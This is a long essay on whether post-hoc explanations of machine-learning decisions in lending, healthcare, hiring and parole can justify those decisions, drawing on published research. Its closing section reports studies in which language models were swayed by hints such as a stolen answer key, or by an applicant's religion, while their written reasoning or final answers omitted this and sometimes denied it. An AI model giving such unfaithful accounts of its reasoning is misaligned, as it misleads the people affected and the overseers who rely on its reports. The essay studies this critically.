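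The decision depends on a threshold as well as the model. The port's 95% repayment rate is high enough for a bank that requires 90%, but a more cautious bank that requires 97% would have grounds to refuse the same person. *The Intuitive Appeal of Explainable Machines* (Selbst and Barocas, 2018) compares a lender that automatically rejects anyone whose predicted chance of default is over 50% with a credit union that sends everyone between 40% and 60% to a loan officer. The lender would reject an applicant at 55%, while the credit union would have a loan officer review her application, even if both used the same model. A counterfactual shows the applicant how far she was from the threshold, but gives her no reason to think the threshold is in the right place.

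Whether a decision is justified also depends on its aim. Selbst and Barocas note that a predatory lender could use the same prediction of default to find people in neglected communities who will accept a higher interest rate than their risk warrants. They think anyone can see this is predatory without knowing anything about the model. They also cite a real case in which Chicago police used an algorithm to list the 400 people most likely to be involved in violent crime in a year. The city had sought funding for the project by promising these people more social services, but it only put them under surveillance. A high risk of violence might be a reason to offer someone help but not a sufficient reason to watch him, and the explanation of why he was on the list would be the same in both cases.

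The last is authority, meaning that whoever sets the rule is entitled to set it. Suppose a software company chooses the cut-off for a public loan fund, and nobody at the fund approves it. The cut-off might be sensible, but it determines how many reliable borrowers a public body turns away, and the company was not entitled to decide that. The applicant would get the same explanation if the fund's board had chosen the same cut-off after a public consultation.

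### How intuition fills the gap

Even so, people often read an explanation and feel that they can immediately tell whether the decision was good. Selbst and Barocas give a convincing account of why.

Critics of machine learning tend to conflate two complaints, that a model is inscrutable and that it is nonintuitive. A model is inscrutable if its rules are so numerous, complex and interdependent that nobody can work through them. It is nonintuitive if people can see which relationships it uses but cannot make sense of why those relationships exist. For example, a marketer might find that the fruit people eat for breakfast predicts which shoes they will buy. This rule is simple, but the reason it holds is baffling. Post-hoc explanations address inscrutability by describing all or part of the rule, but they don't explain why the rule is what it is or whether anyone should use it.

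Selbst and Barocas argue that "intuition is the typical bridge from explanation to normative assessment." Their main example is a model that researchers trained to predict deaths from pneumonia. The researchers found that it gave patients with asthma a lower risk, which anyone who knows a little about asthma can see is wrong. Asthma patients in the data did die less often, but this was because they were used to monitoring their breathing, came to hospital sooner, and got faster and more intensive treatment. A hospital that sent them home because of their low scores would have taken away the treatment that helped them survive.

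The inspection revealed that asthma lowered the predicted risk, but the doctors needed their own knowledge of asthma to judge whether that relationship made sense. Selbst and Barocas ask what would have happened if the model had relied on skin cancer instead. Doctors have no ready explanation for a link between skin cancer and pneumonia, so it would be hard to say whether the relationship was a fluke or a discovery. Selbst and Barocas also cite a study which found that workers who had installed a web browser that didn't come with their computer stayed longer in their jobs. Installing a browser may be a sign of initiative, or the correlation may be a coincidence. An applicant who learns that her browser counted against her still doesn't know whether the employer was justified in considering it.

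People can also intuitively accept explanations they shouldn't. A well-known demonstration of LIME involved a classifier that told wolves from huskies by looking for snow in the background. Selbst and Barocas admit that while writing their article they disagreed about which animal had been pictured in the snow, and had to look it up. The explanation that wolves live in snowy places seems obvious, but a story about huskies and snow would have convinced them just as well. In the two-town case, "you owe too much" sounds like an equally good reason for refusing a loan in both towns, but it isn't a good reason in the port.

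A true explanation may reveal a relationship that nobody can make sense of. Researchers who inspect a model for obvious errors tend to remove those and leave the strange patterns in. Selbst and Barocas discuss a proposal by Pauline Kim that would reverse this default in hiring, making an unexplained relationship unlawful if it also disadvantages a protected group. They object that a strange pattern may be legitimate, because it may reflect a relevant trait that nobody has measured. Finding patterns that people would miss is also much of the point of machine learning. The explanation is the same under either default, so it cannot settle which one to choose. Selbst and Barocas would look at how and why the developers built the model.

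### The kidney queue

Babic and colleagues reach a similar conclusion with a different argument. They argue that an explanation from LIME or SHAP will fail Tom, their patient in the kidney queue, in two ways. It is presented as a motivating reason but isn't one, an objection that concerns whether models have reasons at all. It also fails to give him a good normative reason, because the method does not reliably track moral considerations.

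They define normative reasons as good reasons, which makes this hard to reconcile with their weaker claim that post-hoc methods deliver normative reasons "at most". The most charitable reading is that "at most" sets an upper limit, so an explanation might happen to mention something that counts in favour of Tom's position, such as a low chance that the transplant would succeed. But the software would have selected that fact because the output depended on it, and would have selected a red sports car if the output had depended on that.

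Some of their other criticisms, such as that LIME's coefficients for one loan applicant will not fit another, no longer apply once we assume that the explanation is faithful. The point about moral considerations still applies. A perfectly faithful explanation follows the model, so it tracks moral considerations only as well as the model does, and Tom wants to know whether the model tracks them.

To show what a justification would involve, Babic and colleagues describe an extreme case in which an algorithm ranks 100 patients waiting for a kidney. Fifty are Black, aged 21 to 30 and in good health, and 50 are White, aged 51 to 60 and in poor health. The algorithm puts all the White patients in the first 50 places. Tom, who is Black, is 57th. Suppose he learns from a faithful counterfactual that he would have been in the top half if he had been 30 years older. To judge whether his place is justified,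 he would still need to know how urgently each patient needs a kidney, how likely each transplant is to succeed, and how many years of good health it would bring. He might also insist that race should play no part, whatever the consequences. Babic and colleagues find it hard to see how anyone could justify his place in the queue.

Babic and colleagues consider the argument that if the hospital had drawn lots, the result would be fair however lopsided it looked. A fair draw would put all 50 White patients first only about once in 10²⁹ attempts, so Tom would have good reason to doubt that the hospital had held one. Even if he knew the process was random, he still wouldn't know whether it should have been. Babic and colleagues think a lottery could be a reasonable way to hand out scarce vaccines in an emergency, but the wrong way to allocate organs in ordinary circumstances.

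They compare assessing a justification to the work of an appeal court. In American federal courts, an appeal judge usually accepts the trial court's findings of fact and asks whether the reasons in the written opinion are sound. It doesn't matter whether the trial judge secretly favoured the police. On this view, a true account of what produced a decision is neither sufficient nor necessary to justify it.

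The claim that a true explanation of the model is unnecessary seems too strong, and Babic and colleagues themselves give the reason in a footnote. Evidence that the trial judge had taken a bribe would be relevant, however good the written opinion was. Similarly, if the hospital gave Tom excellent medical reasons for his position, those reasons would no longer settle the matter once he found out that the algorithm had used his race. Facts about how a decision was made can undermine a justification even if they cannot provide one.

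### An accurate prediction of the wrong thing

A decision can also be wrong when the model works exactly as its developers intended. Babic and colleagues return to their example of a flu outbreak, in which doctors treat the sickest patients first, and suppose that Black patients are four times as likely as White patients to be refused treatment. The rule may still be defensible if the White patients really are sicker, but it may not be if doctors are missing signs of illness in Black patients. In both cases, the official explanation would be that other patients were sicker.

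Something close to this has happened in American hospitals, many of which run care-management programmes that give patients with complex needs extra appointments and a dedicated team of nurses. Hospitals use commercial algorithms to select the patients, and by industry estimates these tools cover about 200 million people a year. *Dissecting racial bias in an algorithm*, a 2019 study by Obermeyer, Powers and colleagues, examined one of the most widely used. The researchers obtained the scores of 6,079 Black and 43,539 White patients at a large academic hospital, along with the algorithm's inputs and the outcome it was built to predict. They compared the scores with the patients' diagnoses, blood tests and blood pressure readings.

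The hospital automatically identified patients for the programme if their scores were above the 97th percentile. At that score, Black patients had an average of 4.8 chronic conditions and White patients had 3.8, so a Black patient had to be sicker to qualify. The algorithm did not use race as an input. The difference arose because the algorithm used each patient's predicted cost as a proxy for how much care they needed, and Black patients cost an average of $1,801 a year less than White patients with the same number of chronic conditions. Obermeyer and colleagues suggest that this is partly because poverty makes it harder to get to a doctor, and partly because of distrust and discrimination in the health system.

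To estimate the effect, the researchers simulated a fairer selection by replacing healthier White patients just above the cut-off with sicker Black patients just below it, until the patients at the margin were equally ill. This raised the share of Black patients above the cut-off from 17.7% to 46.5%.

The algorithm predicted costs well. Patients with the same score later had similar costs, whatever their race. At the median score, costs averaged $5,147 for Black patients and $4,995 for White patients. Obermeyer and colleagues did not study post-hoc explanations, but one for a Black patient who narrowly missed the cut-off might read, "If your medical bills last year had been $3,000 higher, we would have enrolled you." This could be a faithful account of an accurate prediction, but it would not justify leaving her out, because low bills are not a reason to give a sick person less help.

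A reader might find that explanation odd and question it, but the questions would come from the reader's own view that care should go to the people who need it. Answering them would take medical records showing that Black patients with low bills were sicker than White patients with similar bills, which is the comparison the researchers made.

How well the ranking can be justified also depends on the programme's purpose. One purpose of these programmes is to save money, so the manufacturer had some reason to predict costs. If that were the only purpose, the cost predictions would largely support the ranking. But the algorithm's stated goal was to identify patients with complex health needs.

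Obermeyer and colleagues tested how much the choice of outcome matters by training new models that differed only in what they predicted. They then looked at the top 3% of patients under each model.

| Share of the total found in the top 3% | Model predicting total cost | Model predicting active chronic conditions |
|---|---|---|
| All costs | 16.5% | 12.1% |
| All active chronic conditions | 10.5% | 14.8% |
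| Black patients, as a share of the group | 14.1% | 26.7% |

Each model was somewhat better at finding what it was trained to find, but the proportion of Black patients nearly doubled. The manufacturer repeated the main analysis on about 3.7 million patients and found the same problem. Black patients had 48,772 more active chronic conditions than White patients with the same scores. The manufacturer and the researchers then changed the algorithm to predict a mixture of health and cost, without changing the inputs or the training method, and the excess fell by 84% to 7,758.

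### When naming a fact is enough

The argument so far may seem too strong. Suppose a bank has a published rule against lending to anyone under 18, and it tells a 17-year-old applicant, "If you had been 18, we would have approved your application." This is an ordinary counterfactual explanation, but it also appears to be all the justification he could ask for.

This is the best reply to the argument, and I think it is correct about this case. It works because the rest of the justification is already in place. The rule aims to protect young people from debts they may not understand, and considerable evidence shows that younger people are easier to exploit. The threshold is set by law, and legislators had the authority to set it. If the applicant knows and accepts all this, he lacks only the fact that makes the rule apply to him, which the counterfactual supplies. The conclusion in step 5 therefore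 depends on the words "by itself", since an explanation can complete a justification when people have already settled the rest.

Few decisions made with machine learning are like this. Nobody debated and adopted the rule that a thousand dollars of debt should cancel out two thousand dollars of income. Babic and colleagues describe a law school that has agreed to consider only applicants' college grades and admission test scores. The school may not know how to combine the two to identify the most talented students, and it could use machine learning to find out. If a rejected applicant is told that her test score made the difference, she learns that the school relied on an agreed criterion. She doesn't learn whether the school gave the test the right weight, which decides the outcome for applicants near the borderline.

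Published rules make it easier to show that a decision was wrong. If the school's list of permitted factors is public and a true explanation mentions a sports car, the applicant can show that the school broke its own rule. An explanation that mentions only grades and test scores is weaker evidence that the school followed the rule, because a true explanation can leave out other factors that the output depended on.

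### Can explanation and justification come apart completely?

Väyrynen places a condition on explanations of why something is right or wrong, and any explanation that meets it is also at least a partial justification. The condition applies only to explanations of normative facts, such as the fact that the bank was right to refuse her. That the bank refused her is not a normative fact, and a post-hoc explanation covers something even narrower, which is why the model gave her a score of 42. The same detail, such as her $15,000 of debt, can appear in both kinds of explanation. It explains the score because of how the formula works, but it helps explain why the refusal was right only if debt of that size counts against lending to her.

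One of Väyrynen's examples suggests a way to test whether it does. If someone says that a philosopher's life is good because she writes the particular papers she does, a listener can reasonably ask why that matters. A good answer would be that the papers display understanding. The loan applicant can ask the same question about her debt. In the mill town, the bank could answer that people in her position often fail to repay. That answer would be false in the port, even though the original explanation would still be true.

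Philosophers disagree about whether the general principle that makes a fact count is part of a complete explanation or only supports it from outside, and Väyrynen leaves the question open. If the principle only supports the explanation, "you are 17" might be a complete justification without mentioning the rule about age. That would be a problem for anyone who claims that a justification has to state its normative premise. The argument above doesn't depend on that claim, only on the points that the principle must hold and that a description of the model gives no grounds for thinking it does.

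Väyrynen also discusses a version of the puzzle from Plato's *Euthyphro* about whether actions are right because God commands them. If God has no independent reason for a command, the command seems arbitrary, and it is unclear why anyone should obey it. If God does have a reason, that reason, rather than the command, makes the action right. A similar problem arises when a bank says "we refused you because you scored 42". If nothing supports the cut-off except that the bank chose it, the score does not justify the refusal. If people with low scores do tend to miss repayments, as in the mill town, that pattern supports the refusal whether or not anyone explains the score.

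Some philosophers answer the Euthyphro dilemma by saying that God's commands are not arbitrary, because they come from an unchangeably good nature. A bank could try a more modest version of this defence by showing that its scores have been reliable for people like the applicant. She might find that persuasive, but the evidence would be the bank's lending records in her town, which she could weigh without knowing that $8,000 more income would have changed the result.

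## Do post-hoc explanations give the model's own reasons?

An applicant who is refused a loan can ask the loan officer for the reasons and judge the refusal by them. If the officer says she owes too much for her income, she can reply that the figure is out of date, or that people in her position often repay such debts. The officer's reasons may be bad, but knowing them lets her challenge the refusal. A post-hoc explanation might let her challenge a model's refusal in the same way, even though it can't show that the refusal was right.

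Babic and colleagues think that an effective explanation should give motivating reasons, which are the considerations on which the decider acted. They think post-hoc methods only appear to do this. Zerilli argues that these methods can come close enough to giving such reasons, at least for assessing a decision.

### Treating the model as a rational agent

Zerilli starts from the philosopher Daniel Dennett's account of three ways to predict what something will do. The physical stance means applying the laws of physics to the thing's parts. The design stance means relying on how the parts are meant to work, as a mechanic does when using a diagram of a chainsaw. The intentional stance means treating the thing as a rational agent and asking what it would do, given its beliefs and desires.

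Dennett's favourite example is a chess computer. An opponent who assumes that the computer wants to win and knows the rules can rank its 20 or 30 legal moves and expect it to choose one of the best four or so. Tracing the current through its circuits instead would take far too long. After the move, the opponent can use the same assumption to explain it, for example by saying that the computer moved its knight because that was the best move available.

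Dennett thinks that if attributing beliefs to something predicts its behaviour well, no further question remains about whether it really has them. Zerilli similarly holds that a network has the equivalent of a belief if attributing one to it helps people predict its outputs, as attributing beliefs to a person helps predict what the person will do. He makes no claim about the network's inner life.

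Zerilli defends post-hoc explanations by arguing that an institution that gives a machine an official's job should hold the machine to the standards it applied to the official, unless something about the machine calls for different ones. People accept explanations from officials that mention only their beliefs and aims, so on this view they should accept similar explanations for machines. No one can follow a human brain step by step either, so a deep network is no worse in that respect.

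Zerilli then argues that such explanations are often enough for assessing a decision if they are brief and predict accurately, whatever people are used to accepting. Brevity matters because people can learn more from a few main reasons than from a detailed record of the process. If a council banned tall buildings, residents would learn far more from the two or three considerations that persuaded the majority than from scans of the members' brains during the vote. Predictive accuracy matters because an explanation is useful only if the factors it names actually influenced the decision. One can check this by using those factors to predict what the system will do with other inputs. The predictions should be much better than chance, and at least as good as those that people can make from officials' explanations of their own decisions.

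A neural network that scores prisoners for parole shows how this might work. It takes 80 inputs, such as the seriousness of the offence and the prisoner's age at first arrest, and passes them through three layers of 10, 40 and 4 neurons. The inputs correspond to beliefs about the particular prisoner, and the patterns learned in training correspond to beliefs about prisoners in general. In Zerilli's very crude illustration, one pattern gives a high-risk score to anyone over 21 whose offence rates above 8 out of 10 for seriousness. Others link repeated offending to high risk and good behaviour to low risk. Anyone who knows these patterns can predict a low-risk score for a well-behaved 18-year-old whose first offence rates 7, without looking at the network's weights.

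This kind of explanation could also give a prisoner grounds to contest the legality of his risk score, even if he knew little about neural networks. It might show, for example, that the network linked high risk to Hispanic heritage and to having a sibling convicted of union picketing. Zerilli thinks methods such as LIME already provide explanations of this form. LIME's finding about wolves and huskies, for example, amounts to "snow indicates a wolf, and this picture has snow in it", which anyone can dismiss as a bad reason.

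Zerilli concedes that these explanations help only someone who already knows the norms of the field, such as what counts as competent chess, fair sentencing or prudent lending. They are offered as justifications, and the listener has to decide whether they succeed. So Zerilli doesn't dispute that a true explanation leaves out the normative premise, but claims that it gives the listener the right facts to assess.

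An explanation can predict a model's decisions accurately without giving the model's reasons. Suppose a bank's model refuses everyone with high debt and approves everyone else, whether they rent or own their homes. If 90% of renters and 10% of owners have high debt, someone who believes that the model refuses renters and approves owners will predict its decisions correctly 90% of the time. But a refused renter who is told "you were refused because you rent" has been given a false reason, because the model would also have refused her if she had owned her home and had the same debt.

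Zerilli considers a case like Rudin's, in which the explanation cites race but the model uses only age and criminal history. He calls that explanation somewhat misleading but still valuable if it predicts the scores, because the correlation is real. It might help a researcher who studies unequal outcomes, but not a prisoner whose criminal record contained a mistake, since he wouldn't learn that his record had affected his score. To be useful to him, an explanation has to predict what happens when one fact changes and the others stay the same, as a counterfactual does. Zerilli's standard can accommodate this requirement because it covers inputs unlike any the system has processed before, but accuracy on typical cases is not enough to meet that standard.

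### A manager who disagrees with the system

Baum, Mantel and colleagues (2022), in *From Responsibility to Reason-Giving Explainable Artificial Intelligence*, want explanations in terms of reasons so that a person can answer for a decision that software recommended. Their example is Herbert, a human resources manager whose company uses software to rank job applicants. The software ranks April low because she is a Black woman, and Herbert rejects her on its advice. He has good grounds to trust the software because it is accredited, and he is in no position to know that he is discriminating against her. Baum and colleagues therefore conclude that he is not morally responsible for the discrimination. If nobody else could have foreseen the bias, perhaps nobody is responsible, a situation philosophers call a responsibility gap.

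If Herbert learned from an explanation that April's university, hobbies and postcode had lowered her rank, he might notice that the university is historically Black and check how the software ranks similar applicants.

In a second version of the case, Herbert reads the applications himself and puts April in his top three. She has relevant experience and excellent grades from Yale, speaks a useful foreign language and has worked abroad. The software puts her in the top ten but not the top three. Herbert's reasons are good but not conclusive, so he should take the disagreement seriously. The software may be biased or faulty, or it may have detected that applicants with April's combination of strengths soon leave for better jobs. Without an explanation he cannot tell which, so his decision will be arbitrary whether he keeps or drops her.

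Baum and colleagues see a dilemma for anyone who wants a person to supervise such software. The software adds nothing when it agrees with the person, and when it disagrees, which is when its advice could improve the decision, the person can't use the advice responsibly. Baum and colleagues concede that a track record sometimes resolves the dilemma. If the software had been right in 80 of its last 100 disagreements with Herbert, he could reasonably defer to it without knowing why it ranked April where it did. But such a record is hard to establish in hiring, because a company rarely finds out how rejected applicants would have performed.

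To resolve the disagreement on its merits, Herbert needs to know whether his assessment and the software's differ over the facts, such as how much experience April has, or over what those facts count for or against. Baum and colleagues illustrate the second kind of disagreement with a bribe that April's mother paid to get her into Yale. In the software's ranking, the bribe counts against April directly, as a sign of poor character. It is also what philosophers call a disabler, a fact that stops another fact from counting, so her place at Yale no longer counts in her favour. Herbert, who has few scruples, agrees that the bribe cancels the credit for Yale, but thinks a rich and well-connected family is a reason to hire her.

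Suppose the software then reports, "If April's mother had not bribed the university, the recommendation would have been to hire her." Baum and colleagues object that Herbert can't learn from this which of two roles the bribe played, and he accepts only one of them. For example, suppose the software recommends anyone with at least 50 points. April gets 45 points for everything except Yale and would normally get 15 more for Yale.

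| | If the bribe only cancels the credit for Yale | If the bribe only costs 15 points |
|---|---|---|
| April as she is | 45 | 45 |
| April without the bribe | 60 | 60 |
| April with the bribe but no Yale degree | 45 | 30 |

The counterfactual about the bribe is true under both rules. The last row distinguishes them, so Herbert could learn what he wants to know from a second, well-chosen counterfactual. The objection therefore applies only to relying on a single counterfactual. Someone still has to work out which other cases to test. Baum and colleagues accept that nobody has yet built software that reliably reports the role and strength of each reason. They propose approximating the system near one case with a simpler one, as LIME does, but choosing one whose workings people can describe as weighing reasons.

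Even that would not settle the case they start from, because the explanation would leave out the evidence, as it did for the mill town and the port. It would list April's grades, language and experience abroad as together lowering her rank, but not how long similar people stayed, which is in the company's personnel records. If the software predicted how long each applicant would stay and used that prediction in its ranking, an explanation could include that prediction. Otherwise, it shows Herbert where he and the software differ, and he has to find out elsewhere which of them is right.

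### What a classifier would need in order to have reasons

Baum and colleagues define motivating reasons by function, so they can describe software as having reasons. On their definition, a piece of information is the system's reason if it plays the right part in determining the output, even if the system isn't aware of it. Graff (2025), in *Explainable AI Does not Provide Reason Explanations*, rejects both this approach and Zerilli's. Graff argues that explanations of black-box models fit neither of the two main families of philosophical theories about what it takes to explain an action by someone's reasons.

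Causal or dispositional theories identify a person's reasons by what caused the action or by what the person tends to respond to. But not every cause is a reason. Tiredness may lead a loan officer to refuse more people, even if the officer doesn't regard it as a reason to refuse them. For a consideration to be the officer's reason, the officer must also take it to count in favour of refusing. Graff calls such attitudes normative and argues that it is unclear how a black-box model's internal states could give rise to them.

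The functional definition excludes tiredness, which is not information about the applicant, but it doesn't capture everything involved in taking something as a reason. An officer who refuses people because of their debts, and then learns that debt makes no difference to repayment, has grounds to stop, and colleagues can fairly call it irrational to carry on. The loan formula will deduct two points for every thousand dollars of debt until someone changes it, whatever anyone discovers about repayment, and nothing in the model corresponds to thinking that debt matters.

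Interpretative theories require an explanation to show the decision in a positive light from the decider's point of view. According to Graff, whoever gives such an explanation must be able to answer further questions about why the decider saw something as a reason, and the decider must have recognisable concerns and beliefs. An officer asked why debt matters can say that people who borrow too much get into trouble, and that the bank doesn't want to lose money. SHAP can show only that debt contributed −10 to the score. A bank employee could explain why debt matters, but that explanation would rest on the bank's concerns.

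The intentional stance helps less with the parole network than with chess, because onlookers understand what winning at chess is and can see how a move might serve it. On Zerilli's account, the network's only desire is to assign risk scores, which he admits is close to saying that it wants to do what it does. He replies that even a trivial goal matters, because a parole officer with the same beliefs about reoffending might have a corrupt aim, such as freeing a friend. A network has no such ulterior motives, but it doesn't care about public safety or fairness to prisoners either, so it has little of the point of view that an interpretative theory requires.

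This dispute is partly about words. If a "reason" is any input that systematically affects the output, then faithful explanations give the model's reasons. Graff prefers to call them causal explanations, and warns that talk of reasons creates false expectations and may lead people to rely on a system too much. Changing the label matters very little to Zerilli's position, since he accepts that an explanation that doesn't mention beliefs or desires can be just as good if it is brief and predicts accurately. The change matters more for Baum and colleagues, because Herbert's problem with the bribe is about what the software counts the bribe as a reason for.

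Whether explanations give the model's own reasons also matters for people who claim a right to an explanation. Taylor (2023), in *Explanation and the Right to Explanation*, argues that the usual motives for wanting an explanation often call for information about reasons. It may be impossible to get this information from an automated system, which Taylor argues threatens the claim to a right. Some researchers hope to make it possible. *Explaining Neural Networks with Reasons* (2025) applies a formal theory of reasons to neural networks, as a first step towards describing a system's goals and how it represents the world in ordinary sentences. The philosopher David Chalmers has called for such descriptions but admits, in a passage the paper quotes, that "we don't yet have any broad and reliable techniques" for producing them.

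### Are people's reasons any better?

Defenders of post-hoc explanations reply that people's accounts of their own reasons are often post-hoc too. In an experiment on choice blindness, participants looked at two photographs and picked the face they found more attractive. The experimenter then used sleight of hand to give them the other photograph and asked them to explain their choice. Most didn't notice the switch and sincerely gave reasons for a choice they had not made.

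In 2019 Zerilli and three co-authors argued from evidence like this that people hold machines to a double standard. They wrote that people are often wrong about what motivates them and good at inventing rationalisations, so no one can inspect human decisions more deeply than algorithmic ones. The philosopher Cameron Buckner similarly thinks that people would seem about as opaque as deep networks if we assessed both without bias. *Making AI Intelligible* (2024) adds that people explained and justified their actions long before they knew anything about the structure of their brains. It concludes that studying a network's internal computations is the wrong way to look for its reasons.

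Before neuroscience, people could give reasons for their actions by saying what they were trying to do and why it was worth doing. A list of influential inputs contains neither, so an account of a model's inputs and outputs doesn't necessarily give reasons just because it also leaves out the internals.

The appeal court that Babic and colleagues describe is a better example for defenders of parity. If such a court can review a decision using a written opinion that may not reflect how the judge reached it, a bank's customer could perhaps review the bank's decision using an explanation from LIME.

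A judicial opinion contains more than a post-hoc explanation normally does. It sets out the facts, the rule that applies to them and an argument from one to the other. An appeal court can review that justification without knowing how the judge actually reached the decision, because the argument would be just as sound or unsound if someone else had written it. If a trial judge wrote only, "If the defendant had been five years older, I would have ruled the other way," the appeal court would have almost nothing to review. Post-hoc explanations are normally of this second kind. Their value lies in being true of the model, so they can't be assessed without checking how the model actually reached its decision.

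Written reasons also benefit the losing party, whether or not the judge knows what actually led to the decision. Wasserman Rozen, Gilad-Bachrach and Elkin-Koren write in *Lost in Translation* that giving reasons supports due process and acknowledges the agency of the person affected. A bank could do this by writing something like a judicial opinion that sets out its lending policy, the evidence for that policy and the facts about the applicant. The bank would then be giving its own reasons for following the model.

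### Living up to the reasons one gives

Peters (2022), in *Explainable AI lacks regulative reasons*, gives a different answer to the double-standard argument. Even if people often misreport what led them to a decision, the report can change what they do next. Someone who says "I rejected him because he lacked experience" takes on a commitment. If she hires a less experienced candidate the next day, her colleagues will accuse her of inconsistency, which most people try to avoid. Philosophers call this effect mindshaping because people shape their minds by describing them.

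Peters supports this with follow-ups to the choice-blindness experiments. When participants chose between the same two faces again, they tended to pick the one they had defended, even though they had originally rejected it. In another study, experimenters misled people about which side of a political question they had taken. Many accepted the false report and gave reasons for the position. A week later their attitudes were still closer to it, especially among those who had given reasons. The reasons people gave were a better guide to their later choices than to the past choices they were supposed to explain.

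Software that explains a classifier does not make the classifier rely on the reasons given. Peters imagines a model that predicts reoffending from ethnicity, while the explanation cites age because age and ethnicity are correlated in the records. The explanation will remain wrong about what the model uses until programmers notice and fix it. A parole officer who gave age as the reason, however, might start to rely on age.

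Peters also thinks that a trained professional's unconscious judgement deserves more trust than a model's. A doctor may not know how they reached a snap diagnosis, but it can come from rules that the profession had debated and the doctor once learned deliberately. A model's patterns come from correlations in data. Peters accepts that professionals absorb prejudices in the same way, so this difference favours people only where their training was sound.

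Peters aims only to refute the strong claim that human decisions are never more transparent than algorithmic ones, and the argument succeeds. It doesn't show how often human decisions are more transparent. Peters knows of no study that has compared how well explanations of human and algorithmic decisions predict later decisions. Part of Peters's evidence that people mostly act in line with their stated reasons is that others rarely accuse them of inconsistency. That evidence is weak for loans and jobs, because a rejected applicant seldom sees the decision-maker's other decisions and so can't spot an inconsistency.

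Self-regulation also comes too late for the first person affected. Suppose a manager rejects a job applicant out of prejudice, sincerely says it was for lack of experience, and then applies that standard fairly for years. Later applicants can rely on what she says, but the first was still rejected out of prejudice and given a false account of why.

Peters (2024), in *Living with Uncertainty*, argues that explainable AI can provide public justificatory reasons for the outputs of opaque systems used in science, where human researchers also have to accept some uncertainty about their conclusions. The earlier objection is only that people who hear an explanation in the form of a reason will tend to assume that whoever gave it will act on it in future, and this assumption is false for explanation software.

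### What if the bank retrains the model?

Banks do change their models, and complaints can prompt them to. Peters allows for this by saying that errors persist "unless human programmers detect and correct" them, but sets aside systems that combine people and software. Most lending combines the two, so the contrast needs to be checked in such systems.

Ordinary retraining doesn't provide the missing commitment. Suppose the bank tells the applicant from the earlier sections that she needed $8,000 more income. While she works towards it, the bank retrains its model on new repayment records, and the penalty for each thousand dollars of debt rises from 2 points to 2.5. She returns with an income of $68,000 and the same debt and years in her job. Her score is now 68 − 37.5 + 12 = 42.5, so the bank refuses her again. A loan officer who had told her the same thing would owe her an explanation of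 what had changed. The retraining procedure fitted the model to the records without using what the bank had told her.

Customer complaints let explanations influence how a model is retrained, but some explanations are more likely to prompt complaints than others. A customer who reads that her ethnicity counted against her will probably complain, and the bank may remove it from the model. But she has no reason to suspect a plausible but false explanation about her age or debts. Retraining after complaints therefore corrects what looks bad in the explanations, which is not always what is wrong with the model. A bank could even satisfy its critics by changing the explanation software without changing the model.

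A bank could also treat its explanations as promises. It could record every counterfactual it gives and test each new model against them before using it. It could also train the model to keep a general commitment, such as that more income never lowers a score. Peters doubts that explanations could constrain a model in this way without defeating its purpose, because a black box that had to follow simple rules would lose the accuracy that made it worth using. That is right if the explanations fix every output. With only a few commitments, the model would lose some accuracy, which the bank could measure, but would still be mostly free to fit the data.

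With that arrangement, the explanations would regulate later decisions much as a person's stated reasons do. The bank would do the regulating. It made the promises, checks whether they are kept and can be criticized for breaking them. This fits the philosopher Jocelyn Maclure's reply to the double-standard argument, which holds that institutions, with their norms and mutual checks, can make up for the limits of individual minds. Maclure presents this as an advantage of human decision-making, but a bank can choose to subject its model to the same checks.

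## When a language model writes out its reasons, does that justify its decision?

A bank that wanted to give customers something like a judicial opinion could ask a language model, the kind of system behind ChatGPT, to write one. The model might write, "Her debts are high for her income, and lending to people who will probably default harms them as well as the bank, so we should refuse." The middle clause is a normative premise, which LIME and counterfactual search can't supply.

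The earlier objection, that a true explanation leaves out the premise, therefore doesn't apply here. Instead, the applicant has to find out whether the stated reasons led to the model's answer and whether they are good reasons.

### Did the stated reasons lead to the answer?

Many models write out step-by-step reasoning, called a chain of thought, before they answer. To test whether this text is faithful, researchers add something to a question that should not affect the answer. If the answer changes, they check whether the reasoning mentions the addition.

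*Lie to Me* (Young, 2026) recounts how these tests developed. In 2023 Turpin and colleagues showed that models could be swayed by hints, such as an answer suggested by a supposed expert, without mentioning them in their written reasoning. In 2025 researchers at Anthropic tried six kinds of hint on two models trained to reason at length. When a hint had changed the answer, Claude 3.7 Sonnet acknowledged it 25% of the time and DeepSeek-R1 39%. *Can We Trust AI Explanations?* (2026) mentions cases in which reasoning models used a hint while denying they had seen one.

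Young extended the test to 12 models, which answered 498 multiple-choice questions without a hint and then with each of six hints pointing to the same wrong answer. One hint was that a Stanford professor favoured that answer, and another was that it came from a stolen answer key. The models switched to the suggested answer in 10,276 cases. Another AI model judged that the reasoning acknowledged the hint in 69.7% of these cases, with rates for individual models ranging from 39.7% to 89.9%. The rate was 79% for the stolen key, but only 36% for a hint that the model had given the same answer before.

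These percentages depend heavily on the method. DeepSeek-R1 scored 75% in Young's test, nearly twice its score in Anthropic's. Young thinks more explicit hints may partly explain the difference. A different way of classifying the same 10,276 cases raised the overall figure to 82.6%.

A cruder result probably matters most to a loan applicant. Young searched for keywords and found references to the hint in about 87.5% of the reasoning but only 28.6% of the final answers. For OpenAI's GPT-OSS-120B, the figures were 93% and zero. Young suggests that models suppress the information, though final answers may also omit it because they are short. Either way, an applicant who saw only the final answer would usually not learn about the hint.

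*Is Chain-of-Thought Really Not Explainability?* (2025) argues that reasoning can be faithful without mentioning a hint. This is plausible if the hint was one of several influences, because an incomplete account can still be true. It is less reassuring if the omitted influence determined the decision.

That can happen in ordinary decisions, without any planted hint. Arcuschin, Chanin and colleagues (2026), in *Biases in the Blind Spot*, tested seven models on hiring, loans and university admissions. Their software made two versions of each application that differed in one respect, such as the applicant's gender or religion, and looked for differences that changed decisions but were rarely cited as a justification in the model's reasoning. In one pair of loan applications with identical finances, one sentence about the applicant's religion changed Claude Sonnet 4's decision. The model described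 the applicant's debt-to-income ratio as an insurmountable problem in its refusal, but wrote in its approval that the applicant's creditworthiness outweighed the same ratio.

Across 2,500 applications, Claude approved members of minority religions 3.7 percentage points more often, a small average effect. But when religion changed the decision, only 12.4% of responses cited it. Either explanation would look like a reasonable justification to a bank officer, who would normally see only one.

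A bank can't easily look up how faithful a model's written reasoning is before using the model. According to *Transparency Disclosures for Chain-of-Thought Monitorability* (2026), Anthropic and OpenAI report some tests of faithfulness, but no leading developer reports a comprehensive set.

### Can a model predict its own decisions?

A language model can also write counterfactuals about itself, such as "I would have approved this application with $8,000 more income." Researchers can check such a statement by giving the model the altered application in a new conversation.

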